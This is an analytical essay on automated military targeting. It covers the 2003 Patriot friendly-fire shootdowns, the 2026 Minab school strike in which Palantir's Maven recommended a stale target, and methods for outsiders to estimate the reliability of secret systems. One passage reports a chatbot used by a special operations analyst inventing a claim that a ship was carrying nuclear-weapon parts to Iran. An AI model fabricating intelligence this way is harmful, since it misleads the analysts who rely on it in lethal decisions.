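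Much less is public about the American fighter that a Patriot battery shot down in April. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the dead pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. A garbled sentence in the Defense Science Board's summary implies that the software classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. In another incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American jet, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The board acknowledged that data were often too limited to establish exact causes, and its full report is classified.

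### Nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's software, displays and procedures were a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. Patriot ran largely automatically, which makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when a crew can't consider each object in turn. But in Iraq it engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

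This is the problem of rare targets again. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven engagements. Across all coalition flights, the rate was about one in 20,000, though it must have been higher for flights within range of a battery, since not all flights came that close. With the same error rate, Patriot would have looked excellent in a test with equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft, making about one wrong engagement for every 20,000 correct ones.

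Testing had already exposed another of the faults, but tests protect people only if the faults they find are fixed. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it.

The crews' training also did not match the conditions they faced in Iraq. British investigators found that crews learned to recognise generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's weapons or to false alarms. Army officials admitted in a briefing that the officers in charge had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft "have atrophied" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

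Patriot did well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. This record is less contentious than Patriot's in the 1991 Gulf War. Patriot's success makes it harder to decide how much control to return to the crew, because a person who pauses over every icon may let a real missile through. The board still recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training, because it expected future batteries to face missiles and aircraft together. It also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

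### Lessons from rule-based automation

Patriot's automation was rule-based, meaning the computer applied criteria that people had written and learned nothing from examples. This made the accident easier to explain, because the British board could examine the criteria and see that they were too broad. A neural network has no written criteria to examine, so investigators would have to infer its rule from tests, for example by replaying the radar track and changing one feature at a time to see which ones mattered.

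The effects of tightening a criterion are also easier to predict than those of retraining a network. Engineers can work out fairly well which objects a tighter criterion will exclude, though they still have to make sure it doesn't exclude real missiles.

Rare targets affect precision in the same way for rule-based and learned software. Both kinds can also mistakenly treat missing information as evidence. Patriot's criteria counted the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter also sends no reply. A learned system could make the same mistake if missing data usually accompanied hostile objects in its training set.

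*Patriot Wars* (2017), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends that armed forces draw on such experience when they adopt more sophisticated autonomous systems. The most relevant part for software like Maven may be the position of the crew, who had the authority to hold fire but almost nothing to base that decision on except the computer's own conclusion.

### What is established about Minab

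Missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and that the local prosecutor counted 156. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

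The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. The New York Times (2026) used satellite pictures and verified videos to show that a precision strike damaged the school at about the same time as attacks on a neighbouring naval base. Just Security cites a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting that base, and fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. No other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told a congressional committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in June that "mistakes are made".

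The site had also stopped looking purely military. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes commercial satellite pictures showing that new walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017. A 2018 picture shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

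### What anonymous officials have said

Explanations of why the military chose this target come mostly from anonymous officials. The fullest is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, based on interviews with people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to Torpey's summary, they described bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much reliance on Maven.

American databases had listed the compound for years as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The people who planned the strike never received the note. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives the same account and credits the Los Angeles Times.

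The old listing is the best-supported part of the explanation. In March, two sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data might be to blame, and Just Security found that several outlets had reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding of the site was out of date. These reports may share sources, but satellite images independently show that a purely military listing would have been wrong.

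There is less evidence about Maven. Officials told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidate targets, and that Maven recommended it for the first day. Some users at Central Command expected the software to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes, and the demand for more than 1,000 strikes in a day left less time to confirm targets.

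The Pentagon had also cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The officials said nobody from these teams reviewed the school site before the strike. A reviewer might have looked at recent pictures or searched for the school's name, but with so many targets in one day, even the original team of ten could not have examined each one closely.

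The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, names only AI as a cause, although the article describes three failures.

### Disputes over the part AI played

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the information that goes into Maven. The contracts do not settle whether a targeting tool should warn its users about old records.

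After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests such a check was feasible, but no public figures show how many stale records it finds or how many false warnings it raises. The change does not show that Palantir was at fault, because makers commonly add safeguards after an accident, whoever was responsible.

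In March, other officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that the cause was probably ordinary human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers who had only old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Comparing new satellite pictures with old ones would have revealed the change, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison.

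These accounts are easier to reconcile with Bloomberg's than they look from the headlines, because relying on software for a check it doesn't perform is a human error. The accounts may also reflect what officials wanted to emphasise. Klare reports that senior officials credited Maven with identifying top-priority targets and helping to choose the weapons. If Maven deserves credit for selecting the right targets, its part in selecting the wrong ones also needs examining.

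Reports also disagree about Claude's role. The Decoder, like Kane and Chaudhry, says Claude suggested the roughly one thousand targets for the first day. Officials told The New York Times that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that it apparently played no decisive role. Nobody has published any Claude output about the Minab site, and there may not be any.

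David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, but he was giving an opinion at a conference. Even if a human did make the decision, we can't infer from that how carefully that person checked the target.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The mission judged that this went beyond negligence. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission wrote to the US government three times and received no reply, so its findings are much stronger on the failure to verify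 the target than on how Maven came to recommend it.

The Pentagon has still not published its own inquiry. In June, senators tried to block Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted it (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). CNN reported that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate intelligence review (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

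Officials told Bloomberg that the main report had been nearly complete for months. Bloomberg also reported, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it.

### Four causes of failure

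Errors in the software, its data, the procedures around it and people's trust in it need different remedies, so it helps to separate them. The entries for Minab come largely from unnamed officials.

| Cause | Tornado, 2003 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the model or rules | Criteria broad enough to fit a descending aircraft | No public evidence of one |
| Stale, wrong or missing data | No IFF reply; no codes for the simpler IFF mode | Old military listing; outdated satellite pictures |
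| Interface and procedure | Poor link to headquarters; weak rules for self-defence; about a minute to decide | 2019 note in a separate system; less time for confirmation; no civilian-harm review |
| Over-reliance by people | Crews trained to trust the system | Some users expected Maven to flag stale records |

Patriot's computer correctly applied bad rules. At Minab, the software may have had no comparable fault. If Maven's job was to rank targets from the records it received, a site listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility could reasonably rank high. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the war largely performed their tasks as programmed. Maven's published accuracy at recognising tanks would not have helped predict this strike, and more training pictures would not have corrected the site's record.

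Torpey also mentions a case that began with a model's error. A chatbot used by a special operations analyst generated a false claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Updating a database would not have prevented this, because the chatbot had made up the claim.

In both the Tornado and Minab cases, someone on the American side had information that could have prevented the deaths, but it did not reach the people making the decision. Other units knew more about the airspace than the Patriot crew did, and an analyst had noticed the changes at Minab seven years before the strike. Better links between databases might therefore improve safety more than a more accurate model would.

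The British board concluded that a working reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the engagement. It also thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Because either could have prevented the accident, the blame can't be divided among the causes in shares that add up to 100 per cent.

### The evidence on over-reliance

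People over-rely on software when they trust its output more than its accuracy justifies, as the Patriot crew is usually said to have done. They also over-rely on it when they count on it for a check it doesn't perform, like the Maven users whom officials described to Bloomberg.

There is good evidence that Patriot's operators learned to trust it. The Ministry of Defence states that crews trained "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and the Defense Science Board described their training in similar terms. These findings aren't fully independent, because the British and American investigators shared information. It is less clear that this crew's trust was unreasonable. The symbol on the screen and the missing IFF reply pointed to an attack, the rules permitted them to fire, and a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them. The people who designed the criteria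 and those who sent the battery into action without proper communications had more opportunity to prevent the accident.

The evidence for Minab is an account of what "some" users expected. We don't know how many there were, whether any of them worked on this target, or what they had been taught about Maven. If an instructor or a manual had told them that the software checked the age of records, their expectation would have been reasonable, and the fault would lie mostly with the training.

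People also make deadly targeting mistakes without AI. O'Connor recalls that the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and that investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. To show that software makes checking worse, researchers would have to compare people who use it with people who don't.

One way to test for over-reliance would be to give two groups of analysts, one with the software and one without, the same target files, with stale records planted in 50 of them. If the group without the software caught 40 of the 50 and the group with it caught 25, that would be evidence of over-reliance. If both groups caught 25, the checking would be poor even without the software, and the software's main effect would be to let analysts approve more bad targets in a day. An accident investigation can't make this comparison, because the accident happened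 only once, with the software in use.

Larry Lewis, who briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot in 2003, thinks the second possibility is a serious danger. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error". He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, pointed out that operators have very little time to review the intelligence. Requiring a person to approve each strike does little good if they see only the software's conclusion and have a minute to consider it.

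### From one accident to an error rate

Accident investigations start with a known failure, so they can show how a system went wrong but are poor at showing how often it does. Patriot is a partial exception because the Defense Science Board published the number of missile engagements and friendly flights, but there is no equivalent for Minab. The public knows of one mistake among the first day's thousand or so targets but doesn't know how many of the others were wrong, so the error rate could be higher than one in 1,000. Investigators could estimate the rate by checking a random sample. If they checked 300 targets and found no mistakes, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of all the targets were wrong.

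The 2019 note stands out in hindsight because we now know about the school, but the unconnected system may have held thousands of notes, most of them unimportant. Counting the notes that concerned sites on the target list, and how many of those sites the military struck, would show whether Minab was a rare accident or the result of a common fault.

An unpublished inquiry is a much weaker source than a published one. The officials who talk to reporters choose what to reveal, and they may want to shift blame to a contractor, a rival office or the staff cuts. The British published their findings on the Tornado 14 months after it was lost, and criticised the aircraft's IFF and the instructions to British aircrew as well as Patriot, which makes the findings more credible. More than nine months after Minab, readers still can't tell whether Maven displayed the age of the record or who approved the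 target. O'Connor mentions reports of "ignored warnings". The remedy would depend on whether somebody saw a warning about the school and dismissed it, or the warning never left the analyst's system.

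## How outsiders can estimate reliability from incomplete evidence

The Pentagon has not released its Minab inquiry, and the US Army classified its studies of how well Patriot stopped Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. But outsiders showed, largely from television footage, that the Army's early claims were far too high. Patriot used no machine learning, but the same reasoning applies to any system whose owner publishes a success rate and keeps the evidence secret.

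### The Army's changing claims about Patriot

About 80 of Iraq's modified Scud missiles came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia. Patriot batteries fired at least one interceptor at about 44 of them. In February 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced at a factory of Raytheon, Patriot's maker, that Patriot had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992).

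Patriot's official success rate fell from 96 per cent in March 1991 to 69 per cent in May and 59 per cent in April 1992, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999). Even the last figure included a few warheads that Patriot had supposedly deflected or weakened without destroying. According to the House Government Operations Committee's *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, the Army believed that Patriot had destroyed as many as 52 per cent of the warheads, but it had high confidence in only 25 per cent.

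*Operation Desert Storm* (Davis 1992), testimony from Congress's auditors at GAO, traced an earlier claim of 70 per cent success for Patriot mainly to two documents. One was a spreadsheet that an Army office had compiled from phone calls to keep itself informed. In several cases, Patriot crews reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The other was a draft laboratory report, which counted a warhead as destroyed unless somebody found damage on the ground. The report covered only a third of the Saudi engagements and relied on one engineer, who reached the sites days or weeks after impact.

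Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, called this kind of assumption "negative proof". He found that in about a fifth of the kills the Army claimed, the warhead may have been heading for open or thinly populated land, where an explosion could easily go unnoticed.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) examined the Army's revised claims about Patriot interceptions of Scuds. It found strong evidence of success in about 9 per cent of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. Another 16 per cent had weaker evidence, including computer records of an interception. Those records are unreliable because the computer could report a probable kill even when the Patriot exploded at six times its effective distance from the target. The true success rate could be higher than 9 per cent, since some successes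 may not have left strong evidence.

### What television footage could prove

News crews filmed many Patriot engagements from hotels in Riyadh, Dhahran and Tel Aviv. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) used the footage to measure how far the interceptors missed. A Patriot interceptor explodes near its target and sprays it with fragments, which are effective only within about 5 to 10 metres. A news camera records 30 frames a second, and a Scud missile travels about 70 metres between frames. Critics therefore argued that the footage could not show whether an interceptor had hit or missed.

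That is true of close misses, so Lewis and Postol looked for misses too large for the uncertainty to matter. They measured the gap on the screen between the Scud and the explosion, using as their unit the distance the Scud appeared to move in one frame. For a gap of N units:

true miss distance ≥ (N − 1) × apparent movement per frame

Subtracting one allows for the interceptor having exploded at any point between two frames. A flat picture can make a gap look smaller than it is but never larger. Lewis and Postol counted an attempt as a clear miss only if N was at least about three, and the average was about ten. In one attempt over Riyadh, N was nine, which they estimated meant a miss of roughly 630 metres.

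Of the 33 attempts they analysed, 25 were clear misses. In the other eight, the Patriot's explosion hid the Scud, but the footage then showed the warhead flying on, an explosion on the ground, or both. They found no unambiguous case of a destroyed warhead. They also acknowledged that footage of about half the engagements couldn't establish Patriot's actual success rate.

In *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), GAO agreed with experts who considered the tapes too slow, flat and incomplete to support conclusions, but it did no technical review of the tapes itself. Stein and Kantelis, two Raytheon engineers, and the physicist Peter Zimmerman made a more detailed case in *Response to Science & Global Security Article “Technical Debate over Patriot Performance”* (1999). By then Lewis and Postol had scored 29 engagements, 28 as failures and one as a possible failure. The three accepted only the scores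 for the eight engagements with extensive ground damage. Another 12 scores depended on flashes on the ground, which they said a falling missile could cause without its warhead exploding. They also reported that recovered debris showed Patriot damage in two engagements that Lewis and Postol had scored as clear misses.

The objection about flashes is reasonable, but the energy of impact probably doesn't explain most of them. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that an intact Scud hit the ground with 2,700 megajoules of kinetic energy, more than the 1,100 its explosive released. But the Scuds typically broke up on the way down, and a detached warhead carried only about 74 megajoules. Still, small test projectiles can produce bright flashes, so the point is not settled.

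Sullivan and colleagues, a panel convened by the American Physical Society, tested the Army's claim without settling every case by assuming, in the Army's favour, that every engagement without evidence of failure was a success. The table applies this assumption to all 44 engagements, and its first row extends the method to the eight failures that both sides accepted.

| Evidence of failure accepted | Failures | Highest possible success rate |
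|---|---|---|
| Extensive ground damage | 8 | 82% |
| Ground damage or a ground flash | 19 | 57% |
| All the scored footage, minus doubtful cases and possible duplicates | 26 | 41% |

Even the evidence that Raytheon's engineers accepted rules out the original 96 per cent. The full set of evidence also rules out the Army's final figure of 59 per cent. The figure in the middle row is so close to 59 per cent that one or two deflected warheads, which the Army counted as successes, could explain the difference. Someone who accepts both GAO's strong evidence and all 26 failures would put Patriot's success rate between about 9 and 41 per cent. The panel reviewed the method but did not analyse the tapes itself, and one member had reservations about whether the bright object on the tapes was the warhead.

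Postol had already challenged the Army's figures by comparing damage in Israel before and after Patriot arrived. Damage was somewhat greater afterwards. The increase could have been due to chance, but it was hard to reconcile with a system that stopped 96 per cent of missiles.

Some of these methods transfer to AI better than others. Anyone can check whether a claim's totals are possible or ask which records it came from, but tracing a claim through classified records required auditors with legal access. Filming works less well, because when software fails to notice a launcher, there is nothing to film. Satellite pictures can expose a wrong strike, as they did at Minab, but one known mistake isn't enough to calculate an error rate. The Patriot footage was much more informative because it covered more than 60 per cent of the engagements.

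### A procedure for estimating reliability

Suppose a government announces that a drone's radar software identifies missile launchers with 90 per cent accuracy. An outsider should first write down the task and the conditions. The announcement may not specify whether the software had to find the launchers or only identify them in cropped images. The outsider should also estimate how much of the drone's expected use the test conditions cover. If the tests took place on open ground in dry weather and the drone is likely to be used in a war in wooded hills, the score applies to only a small part of that use.

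The next step is to find public systems that do a similar task with similar sensors. The closest in this case are the radar classifiers tested on ATRNet-STAR, all of which scored below 35 per cent in unfamiliar scenes. Earlier versions of the same military system and scores for people doing the same work are also useful. It's best to use several comparisons, since two laboratories got noticeably different results from the same network and data.

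Then list the ways in which the secret system differs from the public ones, including those that don't suit your argument.

| Difference from the public classifiers | Likely effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| More training images of real launchers | Higher |
| Several looks at each vehicle as the drone moves | Higher |
| Has to find the vehicle before naming it | Lower |
| Enemy hides launchers and builds decoys | Lower |

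An outsider doesn't know how large each entry is, so adding them up would be a mistake. The list is more useful for deciding what to ask. For instance, if the first entry could outweigh the rest, the most valuable question is how many of the training images came from woodland.

The next step is to calculate the best and worst results that fit the evidence, as Sullivan and colleagues did for Patriot. The last step is to state what would change the estimate, preferably before new evidence arrives. An analyst who expects poor performance in woodland might commit to revising that view if the software identified 80 of 100 launchers in an independent woodland trial. The estimate also needs conditions under which it expires. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* proposes defined expiry conditions where evidence about military agents is lacking. An outsider's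 estimate could similarly lapse when the maker retrains the model or the enemy fields a new launcher.

### Calculating the range

Suppose that the conditions in which the drone's software scored 90 per cent make up 60 per cent of its use, and that outsiders know nothing about its accuracy in the rest. Then:

overall accuracy = 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × accuracy in the untested conditions

Overall accuracy could be anywhere from 54 per cent, if the software is always wrong in the untested conditions, to 94 per cent, if it is always right in them. The range is 40 points wide because 40 per cent of use is in untested conditions, and a better score in the tested conditions wouldn't narrow it.

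If the government then discloses that accuracy is 50 per cent in woodland, which makes up 25 per cent of use, this adds 12.5 points to the 54 already established. Accuracy remains unknown for only 15 per cent of use, so overall accuracy must be between 66.5 and 81.5 per cent. Publishing even this low score raises the worst case by 12.5 points, because outsiders previously had to allow for a woodland score of zero.

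Assumptions can also narrow the range, as long as they are true. The radar experiments suggest that software rarely does better in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones. If that holds for this system, the upper limit in the original example falls from 94 to 90 per cent.

Uncertainty about the inputs widens the range. If the 90 per cent came from 45 correct answers in 50 trials, the true rate in those conditions could be from 78 to 97 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and the overall range grows to between 47 and 98 per cent. The shares can also be wrong. The 60 per cent has to be a share of the real targets when estimating recall, and a share of the detections when estimating precision. An enemy who learns where the software is weak can change those shares by moving his launchers. If he moves all of them into untested conditions, the range runs from zero to 100 per cent.

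### What silence reveals

Economists have studied when a refusal to publish is evidence of a poor product. In Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year.

Suppose four makers sell products that are 90, 70, 50 and 30 per cent accurate, and each can prove its score at no cost. If all four stay silent, buyers assume the average, 60 per cent, so the makers of the best two products have a reason to publish. Buyers then expect the remaining two to average 40 per cent, so the maker whose product scores 50 publishes too. Only the maker of the worst product stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that its product is the worst.

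This reasoning requires makers to know their scores and be free to publish them, and buyers to know that both are true. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds that the chain of disclosures breaks down when the audience can't tell whether the speaker has the information. For example, Patriot batteries in the Gulf War did not routinely record data, apparently because of concern that recording devices might cause malfunctions, so the Army could not have proved a high success rate even if Patriot had achieved one.

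Secrecy rules further weaken the inference that a system without a published score is probably bad. Suppose half of all systems are good. If the owners of 80 per cent of the good systems and 10 per cent of the bad ones publish their scores, a system without a published score has an 18 per cent chance of being good. If secrecy rules cut those shares to 5 per cent and 1 per cent, the chance is 49 per cent, close to the initial 50 per cent.

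Officials' silence about a system's reliability is more informative when they publish other figures about it. They have released figures for Maven's speed and number of users but not for its current recall. The omission is mildly suspicious, but knowing Maven's recall in particular conditions would help an enemy more than knowing how many people use it. A refusal is stronger evidence when disclosure would carry little risk. In 1994 the American Physical Society offered to study Patriot's Gulf War performance using both the footage and the Army's classified data. The Pentagon replied that another independent review would add little. Fear of informing an enemy doesn't explain this refusal well, because the Society was asking for access to the data, not for its publication. The Pentagon may have sincerely thought the question was out of date, but its refusal left the Army's figure less credible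 than a review could have made it.

### Are secret systems better or worse than public ones?

People often assume either that secret systems outperform public ones because armed forces have better data, or that governments keep results secret because the results are bad.

There is a good case that private data improves target recognition. Armed forces hold labelled images of real weapons that researchers can't get, and Maven's scores in Ukraine rose after its makers retrained it on such images. But even extensive private data may not match the weapons a system faces in war. The Army reported that Patriot succeeded in all its tests against missile targets before the Gulf War. Iraq's modified Scuds flew at about 2,000 to 2,200 metres a second, while the Soviet missiles that Patriot was designed to stop flew at about 1,600 to 1,800. The Army and Raytheon adapted the software to the higher speed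 within a week, but the Scuds also broke up as they fell. According to the House Government Operations Committee, at least 45 per cent of the Patriots launched in the war went after debris or false targets.

Evidence from the Gulf War also supports the second presumption. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold* reported that classified Pentagon documents suggested the F-117A stealth aircraft had succeeded 60 per cent of the time, not 90. Five years later, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a declassified review, found that many claims by manufacturers and the Pentagon about advanced weapons were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify. However, auditors tend to examine disputed claims, which makes exaggeration look more common than it is. GAO's *Desert Shield/Storm Products* concluded that American weapons had generally performed very well, though Patriot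 had done less well than first reported.

A secret system can be better than public experiments suggest and still be worse than officials claim. For example, a radar recognition model might score 70 per cent in woodland, far better than any public model, while officials imply that it scores 90. Outsiders who base their estimate on public experiments should allow for the secret system being either better or worse. They should usually adjust an official success rate downwards, especially if officials don't disclose what they counted or how many cases they examined.

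### Common mistakes

A failure reported in the press can reveal a condition in which a system is likely to fail, but not how often it fails. In 1991, a Scud missile destroyed a barracks in Dhahran. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) found that the Patriot battery's software had miscalculated where to look for the missile. The error grew the longer the system ran, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. Other batteries with the same software were likely to fail after running that long.

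Old test results may also not apply to a system's current version. Sullivan and colleagues declined to apply their findings to later versions of Patriot without a detailed technical understanding of the changes, and the version used in 2003 did much better against missiles. Maven's figures from 2021 and 2024 call for the same caution. Outsiders can still use them to ask whether the current version has trouble with snow, cloud and unfamiliar objects, as earlier versions did.

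A vendor's demonstration is weaker evidence than a test because the vendor usually chooses the conditions and decides which attempts to show. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI model can reach level 7 on the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technological readiness, which means a prototype has worked in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Showing only the best attempts can also make a poor system look impressive. A drone that hits its target half the time has a one in eight chance of hitting three times in a row. If the vendor films ten sets of three attempts, there is about a 74 per cent chance that at least one set will be all hits. Viewers who see only that set can't tell this drone from one that nearly always hits, so they need to know how many attempts the vendor made.

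## What governments could disclose, and the case for secrecy

Governments could spare outsiders much of this guesswork without releasing any test images. For example, they could disclose who tested a system or how many trials a success rate is based on. Other facts, such as how far recall falls in snow, might help an enemy more than they help the public. A government therefore has to decide which facts to release, in how much detail and how soon.

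### Seven things a government could publish

The table starts with the facts that would be safest to publish.

| Item | What a reader learns | What an enemy might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested the system | Whether anyone independent of the maker checked it | Almost nothing |
| Testing rules that officials waived | Whether it skipped a check that other systems must pass | That a fault may remain, though not which one |
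| Date of the last test, and changes since | Whether the results apply to the current version | When to try old tricks again |
| Broad operating conditions covered | Where the results apply | Where nobody has checked the system |
| Error rates in bands, with sample sizes | How often it errs, and how much worse it gets in new conditions | Whether deception is worth the effort |
| Calibration | Whether users can rely on its stated confidence | Whether analysts are likely to believe a false detection |
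| Incident counts and inquiry summaries | How it fails in use, and whether anyone fixes the causes | Which mistakes got past the human checks |

There is a strong case for publishing the first three items, because they describe how an organisation managed its testing and contain very little information about the battlefield. Waivers matter more now because the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy lets officials set aside some testing rules. Without a list of waivers, readers may assume that every system passed the same checks.

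A test date is useful only alongside a list of what has changed in the system since the test. For an AI agent, that list would need to include new tools, data sources and memory as well as new software versions. A government could also publish, with each result, the kind of expiry conditions that *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* recommends, and stop citing the result once they apply.

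The risk of disclosing operating conditions depends mostly on the level of detail. If a government says it tested a system in "desert and temperate terrain, by day and night", an enemy learns little that he couldn't infer from where the army trains. But if it says the system was "never tested against vehicles under thermal netting", he learns that thermal netting may be worth buying.

Incidents come last because an inquiry describes a real mistake, which an enemy might try to reproduce. Publishing only the number of incidents is much safer. A summary could also name the kind of cause, such as a software error or an outdated record, without describing the scene.

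### A specimen disclosure

Heron is a fictional program that an army uses to mark military vehicles in drone video, and an analyst checks each detection. The first half of a one-page disclosure about it might look like this.

| Entry | Published text |
|---|---|
| Tester | The army's test command, with no staff from the maker |
| Rules waived | One, on cold-weather testing |
| Last operational test | March 2026 |
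| Changes since | Retrained in July 2026, then checked on 300 stored pictures from familiar conditions |
| Conditions covered | Temperate and desert terrain, day and night |
| Conditions not covered | Arctic and jungle |
| Incidents, year to September 2026 | Three wrong identifications that led to a strike or nearly did, in 1,000 to 2,000 missions |
| Inquiries | Two complete: one software error, one outdated record |

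The second half gives results. "Changed conditions" means that the sensor, viewing angle, terrain or weather differed from anything in the training data. The army set the limits of the bands before the test and counted each vehicle once, however many frames it appeared in.

| Result | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Targets in the test | 600 | 240 |
| Other objects in the test | 11,400 | 4,560 |
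| Recall | 85–95% | 50–70% |
| False-alarm rate | 1–2% | 4–8% |
| Share correct when stated confidence was 90% or more | 85–95% | 50–70% |

A reader can tell from this that Heron is brittle. Its recall fell by at least 15 percentage points and perhaps as much as 45, and its false-alarm rate at least doubled. It also became overconfident, since detections it marked as at least 90 per cent certain were right at most 70 per cent of the time.

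The reader can also work out Heron's precision on a real patrol. In the test, one object in 20 was a target. If one in 100 is a target on patrol, precision would be 30 to 49 per cent in familiar conditions and 6 to 15 per cent in changed ones. An analyst in changed conditions would have to reject at least 85 of every 100 detections as false.

Estimating Heron's overall recall requires an assumption about how often it meets each kind of condition. If 70 per cent of its targets are in familiar conditions, 20 per cent are in changed conditions like those in the test, and 10 per cent are in the Arctic or jungle, its recall would be between 69.5 and 90.5 per cent. Sampling error widens this range somewhat. With only 240 targets, recall in changed conditions could be anywhere from about 44 to 76 per cent.

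The page doesn't show which change lowers recall the most. If the army tested four changed conditions equally and average recall was 60 per cent, Heron might have scored 60 per cent in each, or 80 per cent in three and zero in the fourth. An enemy would have to find the fourth by trial and error, but a legislator who wants to know where the army should stop using Heron couldn't identify it from the page either.

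The enemy learns that nobody has tested Heron in the Arctic, but not whether it fails there, which the army doesn't know either. Nobody can tell how the July version copes with changed conditions, because the army checked it only on familiar ones. The incident rate, between 1.5 and 3 per 1,000 missions, includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

### The case for secrecy

Without published test results, an enemy looking for a weakness has to build camouflage nets or decoys, use them against software it can't examine, and guess from later strikes whether they worked. Publishing that a system performs worse in woodland would spare the enemy this work. The public would also benefit from disclosure, but more slowly and diffusely, and a government can't take the information back if war breaks out a month later.

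Publishing good test results can also help an adversary. If he doesn't know whether his camouflage works against the software, he may have to pay for decoys, jamming and spare launchers in case it doesn't. Once he learns that the camouflage fails, he can spend the money on something that works.

Facts that are harmless on their own may be harmful when combined. If a government publishes the month of a test, a rival could find satellite pictures of the test range from that month, which might show the terrain, the weather and even the vehicles. A large rival can afford to pay analysts to do this, and it is unlikely to publish its own results in return.

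Companies also worry about competitors, who could infer something about a product's training data from a list of the conditions in which it does well. That data may be the maker's most valuable asset. Suppliers with many civilian customers could decide that military work isn't worth that risk, and the army would have fewer products to choose from.

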